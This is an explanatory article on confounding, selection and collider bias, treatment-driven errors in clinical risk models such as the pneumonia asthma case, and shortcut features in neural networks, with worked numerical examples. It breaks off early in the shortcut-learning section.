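# Confounding and shortcut features in models trained on observational outcome data

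## Why treated and untreated people cannot simply be compared

Confounding is the mixing of a treatment's effect with the effects of whatever led people to receive it. It arises in observational data, meaning records in which nobody assigned the treatment at random, such as hospital files, employment histories, and logs of who saw which advertisement. "Treatment" here means any action whose effect on an outcome is in question, such as a training course or a chatbot's reply.

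Statisticians knew about this problem long before machine learning existed, but it now affects more decisions because organisations train models on observational records and use the predictions to decide whom to treat. Such a model picks up anything that helps predict the outcome, including the habits of the doctors, officials or users who made the earlier choices. When those habits change, the predictions can fail. Shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data but are not what the label stands for, can fail for much the same reason.

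Researchers disagree about how to deal with confounding. Some want randomised experiments, some adjust for the recorded differences between people, some report a range instead of a single estimate, and some look for features whose link to the outcome stays stable from place to place. The disagreement is easier to follow after working through some short arithmetic.

### The missing outcome

*The Experimental Ideal*, a draft textbook chapter, uses a 2005 US survey to examine whether hospitals make people healthier. Respondents rated their own health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The average was 2.79 among the 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital during the previous year, and 2.07, meaning better health, among the 90,049 others. The gap is about 59 times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it, but it does not show that hospitals harm people's health. People go to hospital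 because they are unwell, and many are still less well than average after they leave.

Statisticians define two potential outcomes for each person: Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) uses a US job-training programme of the 1970s as its running example. There, Y(1) is what a man would have earned in 1978 with the training, and Y(0) is what he would have earned without it. The effect of the training on him is Y(1) minus Y(0), and the mean of that difference over a whole population is the average treatment effect. Nobody can compute this average directly, because each man either took the training or did not, so only one of his two outcomes happened.

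What an analyst can compute is the difference between two groups:

observed difference = mean Y(1) of the treated − mean Y(0) of the untreated

Now subtract the mean Y(0) of the treated and add it back. This changes nothing, but it splits the difference into two meaningful parts:

observed difference = (mean Y(1) of the treated − mean Y(0) of the treated) + (mean Y(0) of the treated − mean Y(0) of the untreated)

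The left-hand bracket is the effect on the treated, which is the average effect of the treatment on the people who got it. The right-hand bracket is the selection term, which measures how differently the two groups would have fared if nobody had been treated. In the hospital survey, where higher scores mean worse health, the selection term is large and positive, and it may well hide a real benefit.

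*The Experimental Ideal* calls this quantity "selection bias". Many epidemiologists use that term more narrowly, for the distortion caused by who gets into the data. "Selection effect" can cover both, since in both cases the group people end up in is related to their outcomes.

### A treatment that saves lives and looks deadly

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients, and its doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug cuts the risk of death from 40% to 30% in severe patients and from 6% to 4% in mild ones.

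| | Treated patients | Deaths among them | Untreated patients | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 48 (6%) |
| All | 1,000 | 248 (24.8%) | 1,000 | 128 (12.8%) |

The drug lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points for severe patients and 2 points for mild ones, an average of 6 points. But from the bottom row alone, it appears to raise the death rate by 12 points.

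The identity accounts for the whole discrepancy. Of the treated patients, 80% are severe and 20% mild, so the effect on the treated is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−2) = −8.4 points. Without the drug, the same people would have died at a rate of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 6% = 33.2%. The untreated died at a rate of 12.8%. The selection term is therefore 33.2 − 12.8 = 20.4 points, and

12 = −8.4 + 20.4.

The effect on the treated (−8.4) also differs from the average treatment effect (−6), because doctors gave the drug mainly to the people it helps most. Removing the selection term gives the effect on people who got the drug. Calculating the average effect for everyone also requires the effect on people who did not get it, which here is −3.6.

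Severity is the confounder in this example, a variable that influences both who gets the treatment and what the outcome is. A confounder can also make a treatment look better than it is. An old textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, gives the hypothetical example of a worthless remedy for a disease that kills 30% of male and 60% of female patients. Doctors try it on 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Among treated patients, 40% die, compared with 52.5% of untreated patients, only because more of the treated patients are men. The book also warns that choosing the less severe cases for treatment, "perhaps" without knowing it, would create the same illusion.

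### Why more data does not help

With 2,000 patients, the standard error of the 12-point difference is about 1.7 points. With 200,000 patients in the same proportions, it would be about 0.17. As the sample grows, the estimate converges on +12 rather than −6.

A little algebra shows why. The selection term equals

ρ × σ / √(p(1 − p)),

where ρ is the correlation between receiving the treatment and Y(0), σ is the standard deviation of Y(0), and p is the share of people treated. In the hospital, ρ is about 0.24, σ about 0.42 and p one half, which gives the 20.4 points again. The number of patients appears nowhere in the formula. More records of the same kind leave all three quantities where they were.

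Surveys offer a rare chance to observe this, because the true figure sometimes becomes known afterwards. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first covid vaccinations. The largest recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overstated uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited more carefully and by post, was off by 4.2 points.

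Their explanation uses an exact identity for the error of a survey average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the population, n the number of respondents, σ the spread of the answers, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. With roughly 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32, and σ is about 0.5. A correlation of only about 0.01 then produces an error of 17 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

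The pattern appeared again in the 2024 US presidential election. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied the same identity to state samples from a 60,000-person study to measure how well they predicted Donald Trump's vote share. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were as informative as a random sample of at most about 19 people, and the 88 in Wyoming were as informative as a random sample of about 17, so the much larger Texas sample added almost no information. The pollsters had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but this did not fix the problem because Trump voters were less likely to respond than others with the same recorded traits.

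*A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (2023) makes the same point about health records: the common biases remain as the sample grows, and greater precision makes a wrong conclusion more likely. In one respect the problem is worse for treatments than for surveys. A survey that reached every adult would have no selection error, since N − n would be zero, but records of every patient in the country would still not show what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug.

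### When a comparison is fair

In the example, the bias is easy to remove by comparing patients of the same severity. The drug lowers deaths from 40% to 30% among severe patients and from 6% to 4% among mild ones. Averaged over the 2,000 patients, the effect is −6 percentage points, which is correct. This method depends on two conditions, and both can fail.

Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among people with the same recorded covariates (the background facts in the data, such as age or severity), treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. In the example, it holds if severity is the only factor related to survival that doctors use to decide who gets the drug. It fails if doctors also withhold the drug from frail patients and nobody records frailty.

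Data alone cannot confirm that there is no unobserved confounding. Suppose the hospital had not recorded severity, only that 24.8% of treated patients and 12.8% of untreated patients died. A harmful drug that was assigned by coin toss and added 12 points to everyone's risk could produce the same two rates. A more flexible model could not determine whether the drug or severity explained the gap, since both explanations fit the data perfectly. Even if severity were recorded, the same doubt would apply to frailty and anything else the doctors could see that was not recorded. In *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) call the absence of unobserved confounding unverifiable in observational data. They recommend asking how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

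Overlap means that people with any given covariates have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. If the doctors had given the drug to every severe patient, the data would contain no untreated severe patients, and any estimate of how severe patients would have fared without the drug would have to be extrapolated from mild patients.

The job-training programme shows how thin overlap can get. It took in men with very poor prospects, among them former prisoners, former addicts and school dropouts. According to Imbens and Xu, the participants had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, while two large comparison groups of ordinary men, which researchers had taken from national surveys, had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. The larger group had 15,922 men, but only those who resembled a participant are useful for comparison. To estimate the programme's effect on its participants,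 an analyst needs a comparable non-participant for each of them. To estimate the average effect over everyone, the analyst also needs a comparable participant for each non-participant.

Randomisation satisfies both conditions by design. A coin toss gives everyone some chance of either treatment, and its result does not depend on frailty, whether recorded or not. Without randomisation, the analyst has to choose which variables to hold fixed, and holding all of them fixed is a mistake.

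### Which variables to adjust for

Adjusting for a variable means comparing people who have the same value of it, such as severely ill people with other severely ill people. Whether this helps depends on how the variable came to be linked with the treatment and the outcome. Three patterns cover most cases, and each is easy to draw with arrows from cause to effect.

A common cause is a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Severe illness, for example, makes a doctor more likely to prescribe a drug and the patient more likely to die. Comparisons of treated and untreated people need to adjust for common causes. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a New Zealand model built from the primary-care records of more than 400,000 people to predict cardiovascular disease. For one woman who smokes and takes medication to lower her blood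 pressure, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, but it would be a bad idea for her to stop taking the pills. The prediction most likely drops because past episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the risk of disease.

A mediator is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Among people with the same blood pressure a year later, those who took the drug would have no fewer strokes than those who did not, so an analyst who adjusted for that reading would conclude that the drug does not work. Anyone who wants to estimate the whole effect of a treatment should therefore not adjust for its mediators.

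This mistake nearly shaped policy during the covid pandemic. A model of more than 17 million UK adults estimated a lower risk of dying from covid for current smokers than for non-smokers. It was published with a warning against causal interpretation, but some policy-makers interpreted it causally anyway, and France nearly excluded smokers from its shielding measures. Van Geloven and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so part of the harm of smoking was attributed to the diseases. Measuring all the variables on the same day did not prevent this, because someone who smokes today has usually smoked for years.

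In the remaining pattern, the common effect, arrows run into a variable from two others. Many authors call this variable a collider. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give an example from dentistry. Heavy plaque can cause gum disease, and so can a faulty immune response. If a patient with gum disease has very clean teeth, a faulty immune response becomes much more likely. The two causes are therefore linked among patients with gum disease, even if they are unrelated in the population. Adjusting for a common effect, or keeping only people who share it, creates such a link. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that a confounder can cause bias when the analyst leaves it out, whereas a collider can do so when the analyst conditions on it.

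A variable can have different causal roles in different questions. Respiratory disease mediates the effect of smoking, but it may be a common cause of inhaler use and the outcome when the question is the effect of an inhaler. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out that an ordinary regression applies one set of adjustments to all its variables, so there is no reason to expect every coefficient to be a causal effect. The arrows in a causal diagram have to come from knowledge of the subject. Timing helps, since a variable fixed before treatment could begin cannot be a mediator, but two competent people can still draw different arrows for the same data.

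### When the records leave people out

When a common effect determines who is in the data, the bias it causes often goes unnoticed. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) gives the classic account, which concerns pairs of conditions among hospital patients. In a simplified version, a town has 10,000 people, and two independent conditions, A and B, are each present in 10% of them. The hospital admits anyone who has either condition.

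| | Has B | Does not have B |
|---|---|---|
| Has A | 100 | 900 |
| Does not have A | 900 | 8,100 (never admitted) |

In the town, 10% of people have B, whether or not they have A. In the hospital, 10% of the patients with A have B, but all of the patients without A have it, because otherwise they would not be there. Because the hospital's records leave out the 8,100 healthy people, someone with only those records would wrongly conclude that A cuts the risk of B by 90%.

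The distortion is smaller when a clinic also sees people for other reasons, but it can still be large. In *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) built a teaching example of 10,000 patients in whom gout and rheumatoid arthritis were assumed to be unrelated. Among the 1,427 who attended the rheumatology clinic, gout appeared to cut the risk of rheumatoid arthritis to about a ninth. They stress that no later adjustment can repair a study whose recruitment depended on a common effect in this way, and health records always depend on somebody having sought care.

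Real records can show a reversal too. In *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, Ueland, Basnet and colleagues (2026) studied whether diabetes is associated with tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder. They compared cases from a large US medical centre with two sets of controls without a tear. Type 1 diabetes was associated with higher odds of a tear when the controls were ordinary patients (an odds ratio of 1.78), but with lower odds when the controls had all had a shoulder scan (0.75).

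Requiring a scan confirms that the controls have no tear, but doctors scan shoulders that hurt, and a painful shoulder without a tear usually has something else wrong with it. Of the scanned controls, 54% had a previous shoulder injury, compared with 7% of the ordinary controls, and 4% had type 1 diabetes, compared with about 1% of the ordinary controls and of the country's population. The scanned controls are clearly the wrong comparison. The estimate of 1.78 is less certain because the ordinary controls had visited the centre far less often than the cases, so doctors there had fewer chances to record their diabetes.

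The same thing can happen with a treatment or a habit. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a covid app that appeals to people who take little exercise and also to people with symptoms. Among its users, exercise would appear to be associated with infection, and a model trained on the app's data might recommend avoiding exercise.

### Three kinds of prediction

Much of the confusion about models trained on such records comes from treating three tasks as one: predicting the outcome under usual care, predicting it under a chosen treatment, and predicting it in a new place. The example of severe and mild patients shows how much the answers can differ.

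Under usual care, a severe patient in the example hospital has a 32% risk of death, because 80% of such patients get the drug and have a 30% risk, while the other 20% have a 40% risk. A mild patient's risk under usual care is 5.6%. A model can learn these numbers from the records without causal assumptions, as long as doctors keep treating patients the same way. It can use any feature that helps predict the outcome. Bashir and colleagues give the example of smokers' yellow fingertips, which help predict gum disease even though cleaning them would not prevent it.

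A doctor deciding whether to prescribe needs two other numbers, the chance of the outcome with the drug (30%) and without it (40%). Prediction under intervention means forecasting the outcome if a specified treatment were given or withheld. *From algorithms to action* (2022) notes that this is harder than ordinary outcome prediction because it also requires unconfoundedness, and so data on all the confounders. The alternative to treatment must also be clearly defined. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) compares models for statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. Some estimate a person's risk if untreated and others estimate the risk under a "do nothing" strategy, and researchers have to test the two kinds against different calculated survival times.

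People do mix the tasks up. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that built models for patients on heart-lung support machines. The stated main purpose of 11 of these studies was to help decide who should receive the treatment, but all 58 used only patients who had received it, so their data contained no information about what happens to patients who don't.

Using a model in a new place introduces distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. Imagine a second hospital with the same kinds of patients and the same drug, but whose doctors have the opposite habit and treat 20% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones. Now 9.2% of the treated die and 33.2% of the untreated. The drug appears to prevent 24 deaths per 100 patients, whereas in the first hospital it appeared to cause 12. Its average effect is the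 same in both hospitals, 6 fewer deaths per 100 patients. A severe patient's risk of death under usual care is 38% in the second hospital, compared with 32% in the first, so the first hospital's model would be wrong here even for plain prediction.

The same shift can happen over time. QRISK3, a UK model of cardiovascular risk, reflects how readily doctors started patients on statins in the years its data cover. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that a person's predicted risk may be low only because similar people in the data later took statins.

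The forecasts for a stated treatment, 30% and 40%, would still be accurate in the second hospital, because only the prescribing changed, but not in a third hospital whose severe patients were older and had a 50% risk of death without the drug. Even a perfect randomised trial in the first hospital could not have ruled out this inaccuracy in the third.

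## Risk models that mistake good treatment for low risk

A forecast of outcomes under usual care includes the benefit of that care. If a hospital treats one group of patients so well that few of them die, a model trained on its records will give that group low risk scores. If the hospital then uses those scores to decide who can do without treatment, it may withdraw the care that was keeping those patients alive. The best-known example comes from a 1990s study of pneumonia.

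### The pneumonia study

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, which would be cheaper and usually more comfortable. Their 1997 paper, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record held 46 variables, such as age, asthma and blood test results, and stated whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did.

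The team built eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression, a neural network, a program that learned if-then rules, and a method that looked up the outcomes of the most similar past patients. For each model, the team took the patients rated most likely to survive and calculated the error rate, which was the share of them who had died. When this group made up about 30% of patients, the error rate was below 1.5%. For group sizes from 10% to 60% of patients, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 450,000 cases, on average, to distinguish another model's error rate from the logistic regression's.

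None of this measured what happens to patients at home, because the database covered only people in hospital. Cooper and colleagues stated that they had to assume a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, made the same assumption about the rule-learning program. Their clinicians wanted 99% of the patients in the "low risk" group to survive. One set of rules achieved this while placing 35% of the test patients in that group, which made it ready for a trial by the usual standards.

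Neither paper mentions a problem with how the program handled asthma. Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that the program had learned from one of the pneumonia datasets that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana had worked on the original study. According to the 2015 paper, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

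This explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or how those treated elsewhere fared. Asthmatic people may also seek help sooner, or hospitals may admit them with milder pneumonia, and either would make asthma look protective in inpatient records. Under any of these three explanations, a doctor cannot use the low death rate to predict what would happen to an asthmatic patient at home.

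### How the sign reverses

Some invented figures show how intensive care could produce the asthma rule.

| | Deaths under ordinary care | Deaths under intensive care | Share who get intensive care | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | 90% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 10% | 9.4% |

The last column is a weighted average of the two death rates. For asthmatic patients it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, and for the others it is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.4%. Asthma raises the risk of death under both kinds of care, and doubles it under ordinary care, but in the records it appears to lower the risk by 2.9 percentage points.

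The forecasts of 6.5% and 9.4% are exactly right under usual care, but using them to allocate treatment would cause harm. If the hospital moved 100 intensive-care places from asthmatic patients to the others, 15 more asthmatic patients and 6 fewer of the others would die, a net loss of 9 lives.

### Why the most accurate model stayed out of the clinic

The researchers had planned a clinical trial, and the neural network was a strong candidate for it. Caruana and colleagues compare the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The neural network scored 0.86 on one dataset and logistic regression scored 0.77, but the gap was only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The team still judged the neural network too risky for real patients and chose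 logistic regression.

The team knew of ways to repair the asthma error, such as retraining without asthmatic patients or removing the asthma variable, but they worried about errors they had not found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody could have seen this by inspecting the network. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but that error was a single visible number that the team could change.

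In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model to data from the same 14,199 patients. This kind of model adds up a separate curve for each variable to get the log-odds of death, so a person can inspect and edit each curve. Theirs also included a few terms for pairs of variables. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

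This is a good argument for models that people can read, but finding an error is easier than correcting it. In the invented hospital, deleting asthma from the model would give asthmatic patients the same prediction as everyone else, between 6.5% and 9.4%, although their risk under ordinary care is 20%. The model could also relearn part of the pattern from other variables in the records, such as wheezing. An expert could redraw the asthma curve by hand, but would have to get the right height from a source other than the model.

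The asthma curve alone does not show the whole difference that asthma makes to a prediction, because one of the 46 variables counts a patient's chronic conditions, including asthma.

### Jumps and reversals in risk curves

Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they knew it was absurd. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) look for similar errors automatically, from the shapes of a model's risk curves. They reason that biological risk usually changes smoothly as a blood test worsens, whereas doctors often start treatment at a round number. A sudden jump in the curve, or a stretch where sicker patients appear safer, may therefore reflect treatment.

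Suppose a patient's untreated risk of death rises by one percentage point for each unit of some blood marker, and treatment holds the risk at 10% whatever the marker's level. Doctors should start treating at 10 units. If they wait until 15, recorded risk climbs to 15% and then drops abruptly to 10%. If they follow the cutoff only loosely, recorded risk forms a rounded hump instead. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight such cases, combining four assumptions about how treatment helps (for instance, that it flattens the risk or lowers the marker itself) with either strict or loose use of a cutoff. All the distortions in these simulations were jumps or reversals in risk.

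They then fitted additive models built from decision trees, which can represent sudden steps that smoother methods blur. To test for a jump, they compared how well the fitted curve explained the recorded deaths with how well a copy did with a straight line across the suspected jump. To test for a reversal, they looked for points where the slope changed sign. They kept only peaks, because a dip usually marks a healthy range with danger on both sides. They refitted the model on 100 resampled versions of the data to measure how certain each feature of a curve was.

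In the 1989 pneumonia data, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds, after adjustment for the other recorded variables. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and a level above 5 mg/dL indicates advanced kidney trouble, yet the risk of death also fell above that level.

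Lengerich and colleagues compared these results with three generations of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, which together span about three decades: MIMIC-II (24,509 hospital stays), MIMIC-III (27,349) and MIMIC-IV (76,540). Some distortions faded over time. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, although one at 80 remained, and a steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen, another kidney measure, became much gentler.

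Other distortions persisted or grew. In all three datasets, risk rose as blood sodium climbed above the healthy range but fell beyond 150 mEq/L, so patients above 155 appeared safer than patients at 145. In the newest dataset, risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that, a stronger reversal than in the previous dataset. Doctors treating the patients in the newest dataset gave more water and electrolytes at the sodium level where risk began to fall, and their use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6.

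Lengerich and colleagues present the method as useful even without full correction for confounding, and it is useful for finding suspicious places in a model. They also conclude that any accurate model trained on these records will predict lower risk for severely raised sodium than for moderately raised sodium. This follows from the curves, whatever caused them, and is reason enough not to use such a model to ration treatment.

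The further suggestion that extending the treatments to less ill patients would save lives needs more evidence than the shape of a curve. Many people with very high creatinine may be long-term dialysis patients who came to hospital for some other reason, while a level of 4 may more often signal a sudden loss of kidney function. This difference could produce the same hump even if dialysis in intensive care did nothing. The dialysis figures also fit the paper's explanation only partly, because dialysis use already jumps at 3, where the zone of highest risk begins.

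Jumps could in principle be better evidence, since patients just above and just below a cutoff should be much alike except in how doctors treat them. But jumps can have other causes. In the pneumonia data, risk rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80, whereas a helpful treatment started at that point should lower it. The way hospitals record data can also create odd shapes. Caruana and colleagues found no heart rates between 40 and 120 in the pneumonia records, apparently because the database stored every normal value as zero.

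The method can also miss confounding. If doctors treat patients a little more intensively with each step in severity, the recorded curve will be too flat everywhere but will have no jump or reversal. Asthma, the case that started this line of work, is recorded only as yes or no, so it has no curve to test, and finding that error still takes someone who knows that asthma is dangerous.

### When harm leaves accuracy intact

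In the invented pneumonia hospital, checking the model's accuracy after deployment would expose the error, but only after people had died. Once asthmatic patients lost intensive care, 20% of them would die, against a forecast of 6.5%, and a model that ranked patients by asthma alone would do worse than chance. A model retrained on the new records would predict high risk for asthmatic patients. They would return to intensive care, their death rate would fall, and the next round of retraining would restore the original error.

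Accuracy checks can also completely miss the harm a model causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease and wants to treat fewer of them. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and decides to treat only the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

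In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. Under the new policy, the fast group goes without radiotherapy and only 25 of them survive, so 15 more patients die within six months. The policy also widens the gap in survival between the groups, which makes survivors easier to identify and raises the model's AUC from 0.65 to 0.73. A manager who looked only at the AUC would think the model had improved.

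van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under the new policy, treatment changes for only one of the two groups. If AUC rises, the gap between the groups must have widened, so either the group with the better outlook improved or the group with the worse outlook declined. The earlier policy and the new rule together determine which of these happened.

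| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Earlier policy | If AUC rises, the change was | If AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

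The top row covers the cancer centre, and the bottom row covers a hospital that starts giving a preventive drug to high-risk patients. If the drug works, those patients' outcomes come to resemble everyone else's, AUC falls, and the hospital may abandon a model that was saving lives. These conclusions hold regardless of how accurate the model was before deployment. In numerical experiments, AUC rose under some harmful policies even when treatment effects were moderate, in some cases by more than 0.1.

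Another common check is whether a model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 40% of the patients with a 40% forecast have the outcome. The cancer centre's model would fail this check, because it forecast 40% survival for the fast group and only 25% now survive. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. A hospital that insists on stable calibration will therefore reject every model that improves outcomes, along with those that worsen them.

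These proofs do not cover models with many features, or hospitals that already treated some groups more than others, as the pneumonia hospitals did. But they do refute the general claim that a model is safe if it stays accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that draft and current guidance from US and European drug regulators still focuses mostly on monitoring predictive performance. They recommend randomly choosing which clinicians get access to the model, then comparing outcomes for all patients of clinicians with and without access. Cooper and colleagues suggested much the same trial for the pneumonia models in 1997.

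### Prediction under intervention

A trial can show whether a model helps, but only after someone has built a model worth testing. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide a treatment decision should predict the outcome under each option. A single prediction can be enough, for example when a patient's risk without treatment is so low that the doctor may not need to know exactly how much treatment would reduce it.

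The usual shortcuts do not produce such forecasts. A model that ignores treatment predicts risk under usual care, and entering treatment as one more predictor fails as it did with the New Zealand blood-pressure pills. Training only on untreated people skews the sample toward those who were healthier to begin with, since that is often why they were untreated. Excluding everyone who starts treatment later adds another distortion, because it selects people by something that happens after the forecast.

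What works, if the data allow it, is to estimate the risk separately for each level of the confounders and then average over all the patients for whom the forecast is meant. In symbols, the risk under treatment t for a patient with predictors x is

Σ P(death | t, x, c) × P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the values c of the confounders.

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 asthmatic patients with pneumonia, half of whom arrived severely breathless. Its doctors gave ordinary care to only 100 of the breathless patients, of whom 32 died, and to 900 of the others, of whom 72 died. The raw death rate under ordinary care is 104 in 1,000, or 10.4%. But breathless patients make up half of all the asthmatic patients but only a tenth of those who got ordinary care. Weighting the two groups' death rates equally gives 0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × 8% = 20%, the risk if every asthmatic patient got ordinary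 care.

For this to work, the training records must include breathlessness, but the finished model doesn't need it as an input. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend choosing the predictors separately from the confounders, since a doctor can enter only the information available at the time of the decision. They also ask developers to specify the patients who could realistically receive any of the treatments, the exact treatments under comparison, the outcome, and the period the forecast covers. Eligibility, the choice of treatment and the start of follow-up should all fall at the moment of decision, and predictors should date from before treatment begins. The records must also show when patients started and stopped treatment, especially if the forecast concerns years of pills rather than a single operation.

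Even then, the forecast depends on unconfoundedness and overlap. Overlap is limited here because only 100 breathless patients got ordinary care. The estimate relies heavily on these patients, and their death rate of 32% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

The original pneumonia database had no overlap because it contained no patients treated at home, so no analysis of it alone could have predicted the risk of staying at home. Cooper and colleagues recognised this and planned to predict outcomes under each option using another study, which had followed both inpatients and outpatients. That study would have supplied the missing comparison, but the comparison could still have been confounded because doctors had chosen who went home.

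Such a forecast is also harder to check than an ordinary one, because each patient's records show the outcome under only one treatment option. Randomised trials remove this difficulty for the treatments they compare, but van Geloven and colleagues note that trials are often too small, and their participants too narrowly selected, to support individual forecasts for patients in general.

### Simulated patient timelines

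Some newer models learn from long sequences of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, then continue a patient's record event by event, much as a language model continues a text. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes several, including Delphi-2M, which covers more than 1,000 diseases. To estimate a risk, the user runs the simulation many times and counts how often the outcome occurs. Stanford researchers warned in January 2026 that 60 readmissions in 100 simulated timelines need not mean a real risk of 60%, according to *Healthcare hasn’t reached its ‘MedGPT moment’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

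Better calibration would fix that problem but not the confounding. A simulator trained on data from the invented pneumonia hospital would learn that 90% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care and that most of them then recover. Its simulated death rate of 6.5% would be correct but would mislead in the same way as before.

Developers increasingly want to edit a patient's timeline and see what changes. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) concludes that models of this kind can simulate what would have happened to individual patients. *EHRWorld* (2026) criticises earlier models for predicting from fixed sequences, and describes its own, which responds to a series of treatments, as fully causal. But a model can respond to treatments and still be confounded. If a user deletes intensive care from an asthmatic patient's timeline, the model will draw on what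 happened to similar patients who did not get it. In the hospital with 10,000 asthmatic patients, those were mostly the milder cases. Unless the earlier part of the timeline records how breathless each patient was, the simulated risk will be about 10% instead of 20%.

Overlap is a problem here too. *Medical world models in healthcare* cites an audit of 945,707 patient-hours from MIMIC-IV, which found that some parts of a treatment, such as the settings of a dialysis circuit, always occur together. A simulator will still produce a timeline in which a doctor changes just one of those settings, although no patient in the records had that treatment.

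## Shortcut features that stand in for the outcome

The pneumonia models used 46 named variables, so someone who knew about asthma could at least check how a model handled it. A neural network that reads X-rays takes in tens of thousands of pixels instead of named variables. The pixels show the patient's lungs, along with the tubes doctors have inserted, the markers technicians have added and the quirks of the scanner. Any of these can help predict the label.

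### Why training finds shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real use. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer matched shape.

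The training data did not identify shape as the relevant feature. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. Any feature that lowers the loss is useful, even if it is unrelated to what the label stands for.

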